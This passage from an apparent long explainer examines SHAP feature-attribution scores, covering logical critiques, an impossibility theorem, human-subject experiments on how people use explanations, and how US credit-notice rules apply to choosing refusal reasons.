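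The signs of the scores offer a partial defence. The three products have negative scores and the online application has a positive one, so a list of the features that counted against her would be correct. Applying online did count in her favour in one sense, since the bank never offers this loan to branch applicants. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), which gives a similar example, rejects this defence because an irrelevant feature plays no role in changing the outcome either. That is true of this customer's outcome, but the positive score reflects what happens when some of her products are unknown.

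### When the signs don't help

This defence is weaker against a simpler example, adapted from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) with the amounts rescaled. A bank gives all its staff a credit limit of £5,000. Other customers get £6,000 if they own a home and £2,000 if they don't. The four combinations of staff status and home ownership are equally common, so the average limit is £4,500.

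For a member of staff who owns a home, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Average limit |
|---|---|
| None | £4,500 |
| Works for the bank | £5,000 |
| Owns a home | £5,500 |
| Both | £5,000 |

Working for the bank raises the expected limit by £500 if it comes first and lowers it by £500 if it comes second, so its score is zero. Home ownership adds £1,000 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is +£500. The scores attribute her above-average limit entirely to owning a home, although she would have had the same limit if she had not owned one.

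The output jumps from one value to another in these examples, but the problem also occurs without such jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, found it in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. An overview by the same researchers, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), gives a continuous model of two features in which one feature fixes the output but gets a score of zero, while the other gets the whole difference between the output and the average output.

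### How often the scores and the logic disagree

It is much harder to say how common these cases are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that they exist through an exhaustive search of functions with a few yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that for any number of features from four up, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. They also calculated a minimum number of such functions, which for four features is one out of a possible 65,536. They call their limits "fairly loose", so the true number may be far higher, but the proof doesn't show that the problem is frequent.

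*Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports a test of SHAP on six small decision trees. Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP program on every possible case and recorded a mismatch whenever an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. They found mismatches in 43 of 112 cases, ranging from 4 of 24 in one tree to 11 of 16 in another. But earlier work had presented these trees as problem cases, and the program's scores were approximate, so the counts are weak evidence of how often mismatches occur in a typical credit model.

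### Corrected scores

The critics blame the value function for these results and want to keep the Shapley value. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, argue explicitly against abandoning it. Their replacement, already defined in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, uses a payoff that depends only on sufficiency:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the decision,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

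A feature's corrected score is its Shapley value in this game. It is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The bank's refused customer gets 1/3 for each product and 0 for applying online. The homeowner who works for the bank gets 1 for her job and 0 for her home. The scores also stay the same if the bank changes other customers' limits, as long as none of them gets the staff's £5,000 limit.

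Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder correction. It keeps the expected value but replaces the model's output with 1 for cases that get the same result as the applicant and 0 for the rest. This removed all 43 mismatches in the six trees. But it makes no real difference to a yes-or-no classifier, so the customer with three products would still get her largest score for applying online.

An applicant can't learn from the corrected scores, or from other Shapley values, whether she must fix one problem or two. Létoffé and colleagues proved that the scores are the same whether the game uses sufficient sets or sets whose change could reverse the decision. They present the underlying theorem as new, but it is an instance of the older result that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values.

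The scores also don't measure how heavily a feature counted beyond its role in guaranteeing the decision. Suppose an applicant falls one point short of approval, and improving any one of her ten features would gain her at least a point. Then only the full set of features guarantees the refusal, and each feature gets 1/10, whether it took 1 point or 150 off her total. A set that leads to refusal 99% of the time has a payoff of zero, the same as a set that never leads to refusal. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted in her favour.

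The corrected scores are also harder to compute. For some logical circuits, a program can calculate ordinary SHAP scores quickly, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. The researchers' program, nuSHAP, therefore estimates them from random orders of the features. For complex models, it tests sufficiency against a sample of cases instead of every possible input. If the sample is the training data, it may contain nobody else with an applicant's exact income, and her income alone would then pass the test.

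Létoffé and colleagues compared the two programs on 11 datasets in 2026. They measured how far the rankings agreed among the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first places. The average was 0.84 for the iris flowers and zero for images of handwritten digits. For the Adult data, it was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on whether they ignored the signs of the SHAP scores. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for some of the datasets. Two random rankings would score about 0.14 for the 14 Adult features and nearly 0.5 for the four iris features, so the agreement on the Adult data is weak but better than chance.

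The comparison shows that the two programs measure different things. It can show which is right only if we already accept that a good score should track sufficient reasons.

### Different models with the same scores

The third objection applies even if we don't require sufficient reasons. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the model behaves near an applicant, such as whether her score would rise or fall if her income went up a little.

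Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average, which is the efficiency axiom again. They call a method linear if, when the model's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

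An example with one feature shows why these properties are a problem. Two lenders score applicants on income alone, and the five incomes below are equally common. The first lender favours higher incomes, while the second runs a subsidised scheme for people on low incomes.

| Income | First lender's score | Second lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 580 | 820 |
| £20,000 | 590 | 610 |
| £30,000 | 600 | 600 |
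| £40,000 | 610 | 590 |
| £50,000 | 820 | 580 |

The average score is 640 at both lenders, so if an applicant earns £30,000, her income gets an attribution of −40 at each, even though a pay rise would raise her score at the first and lower it at the second. Her attribution can also change when the scores for incomes near hers do not. If the first lender gave people on £50,000 a score of 320 instead of 820, its average would fall to 540 and her attribution would become +60.

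The general proof uses the same idea. If a model depends on only one feature, linearity and completeness imply that the other features get zero and that this feature gets the whole difference between the applicant's output and the average. The model's behaviour near the applicant fixes her output, but its behaviour far from her can move the average, and hence the attribution, to any number. So for any two patterns of behaviour near her, there are two models, one following each pattern, that give the feature the same attribution.

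A test that uses only the attributions can't distinguish those two models. According to the theorem, its lowest success rate among models in which the score rises with income and its lowest success rate among models in which the score falls with income can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss already achieves this total, with 1/2 for each. SHAP satisfies the theorem's two conditions, but they don't guarantee useful answers to this kind of question. Sarpong and Commey describe the result differently, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

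The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's, and that some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with the necessary adjustments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't. The theorem also wouldn't apply to a lender that forces its model's score to rise with income, because this rules out the second lender's model, but the applicant would then know the direction of income's effect without an attribution.

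The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be informative about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, in which $a$ varies randomly. For a person at $x = 1$, and with a suitable reference distribution, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for a quarter to a half of the models.

### Reading the sign, and asking the model

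Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and examined 20 test cases per network. The tasks included predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the applicant's own values, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on the images.

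The first task was a harsher test of SHAP than the theorem. The researchers predicted the direction from the attribution alone, ignoring whether the person's value was above or below average. Suppose a linear model adds 10 points for every £1,000 of income. People with above-average incomes get a positive attribution and people with below-average incomes get a negative one, but a pay rise would help them all. Even for this model, the sign alone would seem to predict the direction no better than a random guess, whereas the sign together with the person's income would always give the right direction. The experiment therefore shows that the sign alone is a poor guide, but not that people who use it more carefully would do as badly.

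Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The same inference would be wrong for the homeowner at the bank, whose job got a score of zero only because +£500 and −£500 cancelled out.

Running the model with a changed input is a more reliable way to find out what the change would do. At either lender, a single run with an income of £40,000 would show whether a £10,000 pay rise helps. The slope works only for very small changes, and it is useless for decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere.

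Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range. The test runs the model at random values within the range, and it never reports a difference where there is none. Suppose the output can't change by more than one unit per unit of the feature, and an auditor wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 within a range 0.05 wide. If the output changes by that much somewhere in the range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.02 wide. Each run then has at least a 40% chance of finding a difference, and five runs have at least a 92% chance. If the largest change is at the edge of the range, the stretch may be only half as wide, and a similar chance takes 11 runs.

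The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, which is still fewer than the 37,000 samples used in the QII timings.

### How far the defence goes

Defenders of the scores can reply that each score in these examples is what its definition requires, and that the mistake is using it to answer a different question. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take this view of attribution in general. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers.

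Part of the dispute with Marques-Silva's group comes from an ambiguity in the word "influence". Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva quote this in their criticism, but they apply it to a feature that couldn't have affected a particular person's result. The statement holds for a feature that never affects the model's output. The axioms don't guarantee a score of zero for a feature that was irrelevant only to this person's result, or a nonzero score for every feature that mattered.

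Other users defend SHAP because it has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour and that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP need reassessment. They are right about popularity, but their call for reassessment goes further than their evidence, since they haven't shown that the problem affected any of those conclusions.

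For a person who asks why she was refused, the defence works only if she wants to know which features set her apart from other applicants, and by how much. She can learn that from the scores but not from a list of sufficient reasons. But people who ask for the reason usually want to know what mattered in their own case. The bank's homeowner wouldn't accept her home as the reason for her limit, even if the bank explained the averaging carefully.

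The bank gives her colleague, who rents, the same £5,000 for the same reason. His scores are +£1,000 for his job and −£500 for not owning a home, while hers are zero for her job and +£500 for owning one. Both sets of scores are correct by definition, but neither shows that the rule for staff ignores housing.

Merrick and Taly suggest making separate comparisons when an average hides large differences, and that would help here. Compared with homeowners who don't work for the bank, the homeowner on the staff gets −£1,000 for her job and nothing for her home. Compared with renters who don't work for the bank, she gets +£1,000 for her job and +£2,000 for her home. Compared with other staff, she gets zero for both features. The +£500 for her home therefore comes entirely from the comparison with those renters.

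The bank can also check a reason before giving it. By running the model twice, it could see that owning a home makes no difference to the decision for this member of staff. With more features, changing one at a time could miss cases like the guarantor or the house, so the bank would have to test combinations too. There are fast methods for finding a sufficient reason in decision trees, but finding even one is hard for some other kinds of model.

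A lender needs such checks more if its model relies heavily on interactions, as sums of deep decision trees can. In such a model, a feature may have a negative share of the score even though it made no difference to this applicant's score. If the model only adds up points, a negative share means that the feature lowered the score compared with the average, although it may not have affected the decision.

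## What people do with the scores

Researchers have run experiments on whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the model, and whether it improves their decisions. Evidence about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others. An applicant may like an explanation that doesn't help them understand the model, and a loan officer who understands the model better may still not make better decisions.

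### Dividing credit in problems people already understand

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with people's intuitions in their 2017 paper. They gave two simple problems to participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 30 people divided a patient's sickness score between fever and cough. The patient had both symptoms and a score of 2, while a patient with only one symptom would score 5 and a patient with neither would score 0. In the second, 52 people divided the credit for $5 earned by three men, who were paid according to the best result any of them achieved. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly.

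SHAP gives each symptom 1 point and the three men $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods, though Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people gave those answers. The symptom problem is also easy, because any rule that treats the two symptoms alike and divides the whole score between them gives each 1 point.

The participants knew the rule and had to produce the numbers, whereas an applicant sees the numbers and has to work out what the model does. The patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 if the cough went away, but someone who read only that fever and cough contribute +1 each would expect it to fall to 1. An attribution that people agree with when they know the model can therefore mislead people who don't know it.

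Testing whether people understand a model requires asking them to predict what it will do. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) cite an earlier experiment in which SHAP explanations significantly improved such predictions. They point out that this doesn't show that SHAP helps people notice when the model is wrong.

### How fair a decision seems

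For the people whom a decision affects, researchers have mostly measured whether an explanation makes it seem fair. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation:

| Style | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| Input influence | A number for each feature, showing how strongly it counted for or against her |
| Sensitivity | How much each feature would have to change to alter the decision |
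| Case-based | The most similar case in the model's training data |
| Demographic | How the model classed other people of her age, sex, income or occupation |

They cite QII as an example of the first style, but they wrote all the explanations themselves, about fictional people who had received unfavourable decisions about a loan, an insurance price, a promotion or a flight, or whose bank account had been frozen. The experiments therefore tested how people react to a list of signed numbers, not whether the numbers QII calculates are helpful.

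In the first study, 19 people in a British city thought aloud while they read 15 cases. One participant accepted that an applicant's existing debts were relevant but found his score of −7 for them "kinda out of proportion". She couldn't tell from the list whether 7 was too much. Some participants preferred sensitivity explanations because these explanations showed what the applicant could do next, such as ask for a smaller loan.

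The researchers then ran two online studies. In one, 325 people each read 12 cases and saw either one style of explanation throughout or none. The style made little difference, though it had a significant effect on whether the factors seemed appropriate and a barely significant one on whether the process behind a loan decision seemed fair. These tests appear to compare the four styles with one another, so they don't show whether any explanation was better than none.

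In the other study, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation. This time the style clearly affected perceived fairness. Case-based explanations did worst, consistently below sensitivity explanations and sometimes below the others. The two studies probably differed because people notice the style of an explanation more when they can compare it with another. An applicant who receives a single refusal is closer to the participants in the first online study, for whom the style hardly mattered.

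Binns and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the decision was made. Their answers had a correlation of 0.40 with how fair they found the process, which in turn had a correlation of 0.69 with whether they thought the outcome was deserved. The answers reflect only whether participants felt they understood, because there was no real model behind the decisions.

### When an explanation should make a decision seem less fair

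*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested the same four styles with a real model, a logistic regression that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. It used the data behind COMPAS, a commercial risk score. For each of six defendants, 160 Mechanical Turk workers rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made its prediction. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction. Half of the workers saw a version of the model whose training data the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

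A useful explanation should make people more critical of an unfair prediction, so a high rating was not always a good result. Participants gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race and to the unadjusted model. The gap between the race-dependent predictions and the others was significantly wider with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations. This makes sense because a sensitivity explanation stated outright that the defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been of another race.

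The effect depended on participants' views of race and machine learning. About a third considered race a fair or neutral factor to use, and they did not rate the unadjusted model as less fair than the adjusted one. The researchers had expected sensitivity explanations to be best at exposing the problem in the unadjusted model, but this pattern was significant only when their analysis included participants' views on race. Input influence explanations, which were the worst at exposing an unfair prediction, further raised fairness ratings among people who already trusted machine learning.

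Dodge and colleagues' experiment used "input influence" in a different sense from QII. The researchers displayed the model's coefficients as rows of plus and minus signs, which were the same for every defendant. Under QII, race on its own would have had an influence only for defendants whose prediction depended on it.

SHAP values in log-odds would have been less helpful because, in a linear model, they give every defendant of the same race the same contribution for race, whether or not race changed the defendant's prediction. The experiment is therefore better evidence against explaining this kind of model in log-odds than against explaining its decisions with QII.

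Case-based explanations again seemed less fair to participants than input influence explanations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both experiments are early, and their participants judged decisions about someone else. A person who has just been denied a loan may interpret the same numbers very differently.

### Students, fraud analysts and false alarms

Many models raise an alert for a person to check rather than making the final decision. Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps people check these alerts. They trained a random forest on five features from the Adult data and showed its results to 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course. The students had to say whether the model was right to class a person as earning more than $50,000.

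The students saw ten cases twice, first with the person's features and the model's confidence score, and then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more. In a separate round, they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it.

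One weakness of this design is that students may have stuck to their first answer when they saw a case again. A second experiment showed each case only once and also found no significant difference. A more serious limitation is that each case had only five features. The researchers had expected SHAP to save time or effort only when a case had too many features to take in at once.

SHAP did affect how the students reasoned, at least by their own account. In 22 written reports, they mentioned the person's features most often and the confidence score next. They took plausible SHAP values as a sign that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the model's confidence in their heads when the values looked odd. One group discounted a low probability because the feature lowering it most was a capital gain, which should have raised it. This is a sensible way to use an explanation, but it didn't make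 the students noticeably more accurate.

Professional reviewers might do better, since they know more about the cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a test at a real company, where analysts decided which payments to an online retailer to accept. They saw only the payments the model was uncertain about. The model's score is little help in such cases, so an explanation could help more than it could with the students.

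A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), compared five displays: the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data and score with an explanation from TreeSHAP, LIME or a third method, TreeInterpreter. Comparing the first two displays shows what the score adds, and comparing the second with the last three shows what the explanation adds. The researchers also predicted that explanations from an improvised method would do worse than those from established ones. If analysts did equally well with both, the particular numbers in a SHAP explanation could hardly be what helped them. But only three analysts took part, so one person's habits could easily produce or hide a difference.

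### Following the model when it is wrong

More recent experiments look separately at cases where the AI is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a large language model, some of them deliberately persuasive. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, though response times varied widely.

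A made-up example shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right about 75 of 100 loan applications:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions the loan officer follows (of 75) | 60 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions she follows (of 25) | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong predictions she overrules | 15 | 12 |
| Her correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 75 |

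She follows the model more often and gets as many decisions right as before, but the model now misleads her about three more applicants. An experiment that measured only accuracy would find no effect. This could in principle explain the result with the students, who may have given different answers with and without SHAP even though their accuracy was similar. But the 2026 experiment used persuasive prose, and a table of SHAP values might not have the same effect.

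To study wrong predictions, researchers need a model that makes enough of them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a task that people solved a little less than 70% of the time and simple models more than 95% of the time. The researchers first scripted the AI's suggestions so that 11 out of 15 were right. In a second round, they used SHAP to explain a linear model deliberately trained badly to reach the same accuracy. However, reviewers may behave differently with a better model, because they have less reason to question one that is wrong in one case out of twenty than one that is wrong in one out of four.

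Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest recent test of SHAP itself in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They recruited 421 Americans through Prolific to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction, with a bonus for accuracy.

Two models had nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. The first used two features that participants could see but not interpret, because the researchers had rescaled and labelled them "Feature X" and "Feature Y". The second used only familiar features, such as living area and year of construction. Participants could therefore learn more from the first model.

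Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw SHAP values. A third group saw SHAP values with certain features highlighted. To choose these features, the researchers applied the Shapley value to a different payoff: how much the prediction could improve on people's own guesses, given what those guesses already took into account. With the first model, participants reduced their average error by the following amounts:

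| Explanation | Reduction in error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50–6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47–6.28 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50–7.38 |

Ordinary SHAP made no visible difference, but the highlights improved people's estimates by about one point. This suggests that people can use an explanation if it shows them what the model accounts for and they don't. SHAP values don't show this, because a feature can have a large effect on the prediction even if the person has already allowed for it.

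The highlights did not always help. With the second model, the group that saw them reduced its error by 5.31 points, compared with an average reduction of 5.96 across all three groups. If the groups counted about equally, the other two must have averaged about 6.3, so people seem to have done better without the highlights. Guo and colleagues designed the task so that one model would have something to add, and they call for tests in real workplaces. To choose the highlights, an organisation would need a record of the decisions its staff made without the model, and many lenders may not have one.

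Relying more on an AI can improve people's judgments. Guo and colleagues also analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%. Many of them would therefore have done better to trust the AI more.

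### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in task, participants and display all at once, so it is hard to tell why some explanations help and others don't. The house-price study is the most informative about display because it kept the task the same and changed only the model and what people saw. Its results show that the display matters and that its effect depends on the model.

Some evidence suggests that expertise matters too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge feedback from tutors, cites earlier research in which non-experts were more likely to rely too much on AI because they were less able to tell whether it was right. It also cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. By contrast, Weerts and colleagues mention an experiment in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its mistakes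 on unusual cases. An explanation may help people catch errors when it gives them something they can check against their own knowledge, and may mainly reassure them when it doesn't. None of these experiments tests that idea directly.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. In its first study, the researchers reveal information in stages to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the explanation. The paper also recommends measuring how well people perform and recover from the AI's errors, not just how confident they feel. For a lender, this would mean counting how many of the model's mistakes its loan officers catch with and without SHAP, not just asking them whether they find SHAP useful.

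### Data scientists and conflicting explanations

Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models, according to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022).

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies about what they do when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

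The researchers turned these criteria into measures. Suppose one method lists missed payments, income and debts as an applicant's top three features, in that order, and another lists income, missed payments and debts. Their feature agreement is 1 because the lists contain the same features, but their rank agreement is 1/3 because only debts has the same rank in both.

They then compared six methods: KernelSHAP, LIME and four methods that use the slope of the model's output. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

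| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants, 7 features, neural network | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| News articles, top 11 words | All 15 pairs | Most pairs put fewer than 10% of the words in the same place |
| Photographs, divided into regions | KernelSHAP and LIME | 85% of the top regions were in the same place |
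| Photographs, single pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Almost no correlation between the rankings (0.001) |

Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the defendants' data, which has seven. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can't explain the results for the defendants, because the researchers used all 128 coalitions. A slope and a Shapley value measure different things, which makes much of the disagreement less surprising.

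Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions to see how people choose between them. Participants saw at least some disagreement in 96% of the pairs, but the researchers had picked pairs with various levels of agreement, so this doesn't reflect how often methods disagree in practice. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered, and Gradient × Input, a slope-based method, 7% of the time.

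A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation matched the person's intuition better. These reasons have little to do with whether the explanation was right about the model. Relying on intuition is risky because a correct explanation of a bad model ought to look strange. If a lender's model penalises people for their postcode, a data scientist who prefers the more sensible-looking explanation may reject the one that reveals the problem.

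Participants also answered questions about their own work. Of the 14 who had met disagreements between explanations there, seven had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation reflected the model. The study's summary reports that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, but that figure covers only these 14 people. The sample is small, but the answers fit the interviews and suggest that SHAP's popularity is partly due to its reputation.

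Researchers have since proposed two responses. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes how the model is trained so that developers can control how much the explanation methods disagree about it. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but methods can agree and still be misleading. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, which would give data scientists a better basis for choosing a method than personal preference.

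## Use in credit notices and legal rights to an explanation

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her how to get them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons for its decision. It isn't enough to say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

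The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, described the purposes of this duty in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition among lenders.

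### What counts as a principal reason

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, requires little detail about each reason. A lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence" and doesn't have to explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant. The rules don't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

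The rules are stricter about which features the lender names. It must name features that it actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how that feature, such as the age of her car, relates to credit risk. The notice needs only the name of the feature, so an influence score is the lender's evidence for choosing that name, not itself a reason in the legal sense.

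For decisions based on a credit score, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose. The lender can find the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. If the score is a sum of points, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, both methods rank features by

$$g_i(x_i) - E_G[g_i(X_i)],$$

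where $G$ is the comparison group. This is also the feature's interventional SHAP value with $G$ as the reference distribution. For a traditional scorecard, then, the official interpretation already allows a lender to choose its reasons by SHAP values, with either of two reference groups.

A model with interactions between features does not assign each feature a separate number of points, so neither of the two approved methods applies directly. The interpretation also allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. SHAP is a natural extension of both, but other extensions are possible, and the two approved methods can give different results.

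### From SHAP values to four reasons

Before calculating anything, the lender has to establish which step of its process led to the refusal. If its software automatically rejected the applicant for a recent bankruptcy before the model ran, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If she passed the model and a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. SHAP values for the model would be irrelevant in both cases.

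Suppose the model did refuse her. It adds up points for seven features, and the cutoff is 460. Her SHAP values depend on the reference group:

| Feature | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the cutoff | SHAP value, all applicants | SHAP value, just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 95 | 65 | −55 | −25 |
| Income | 50 | 80 | 80 | −30 | −30 |
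| Recent credit applications | 45 | 73 | 60 | −28 | −15 |
| Card balances | 30 | 55 | 53 | −25 | −23 |
| Loan balances | 35 | 55 | 55 | −20 | −20 |
| Time at address | 60 | 77 | 77 | −17 | −17 |
| Time with employer | 90 | 65 | 80 | +25 | +10 |
| Total | 350 | 500 | 470 | −150 | −120 |

Many people just above the cutoff have also missed payments, so her own missed payments stand out less in that comparison.

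The lender then decides whether to group related features. It might combine card and loan balances under "debts", since an applicant would probably see them as one problem. With four reasons in the notice, these two choices give four different lists:

| Reference group | Balances | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Separate | Missed payments | Income | Recent applications | Card balances |
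| All applicants | Combined | Missed payments | Debts | Income | Recent applications |
| Just above the cutoff | Separate | Income | Missed payments | Card balances | Loan balances |
| Just above the cutoff | Combined | Debts | Income | Missed payments | Time at address |

Her main reason could be missed payments, income or debts. The official interpretation allows both reference groups and doesn't mention grouping, so a lender could probably defend any of these lists.

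Grouping causes a further difficulty when features interact. Suppose a model takes off 60 points only if an applicant has a low income, high card balances and high loan balances, and the reference case has none of these problems. Each feature gets −20, so the two balances add up to −40. But if the lender treats the two balances as a single feature, debts and income get −30 each. Debts are therefore twice as important as income in the first calculation and equally important in the second.

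Small differences in points can decide which features appear in the notice. In the last list, time at address takes fourth place with −17, ahead of recent applications with −15. If the lender estimates the averages from 100 randomly chosen applicants just above the cutoff, and the points for each of the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 20, their order will be wrong about a quarter of the time. The ranking can also change if the lender explains the decision instead of the score.

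Finally, the lender has to put the reasons into words. A CFPB sample form has a checklist that includes "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender might tick this box for "debts", but the model in the example never compares debts with income. If the lender also used the entry for her low income, the two reasons would be combined into one and a fifth feature would move onto the list. Under Regulation B's notes on the forms, ticking the closest entry isn't enough if it isn't the factor the lender used.

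More helpful wording in a credit notice can go beyond what the attribution scores show. "Too short a period of residence" is more useful to an applicant than "length of residence", but a negative SHAP value alone doesn't justify it, because the value doesn't show that a longer residence would raise her credit score.

When one of the model's inputs is a score bought from a credit bureau, SHAP may identify "credit score" as the main reason for a refusal, and the applicant learns little about what was wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose a credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. According to the CFPB, listing those factors doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for the refusal.

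### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the 2022 circular, it said that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In an endnote, it acknowledged that some lenders may rely on post-hoc explanation methods, which would include SHAP and QII. It said that these methods approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the methods' accuracy.

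This description fits LIME better than TreeSHAP, which can calculate exact Shapley values for the game the lender has chosen. But exact values don't show that the features with the largest scores were the principal reasons for the refusal, so a lender would still have that to validate.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders can't rely on the sample checklist if its entries don't specifically and accurately describe the reasons for their decision. Lenders must give the real reasons even when these would surprise people, as they might if a model uses data not usually found in a credit file.

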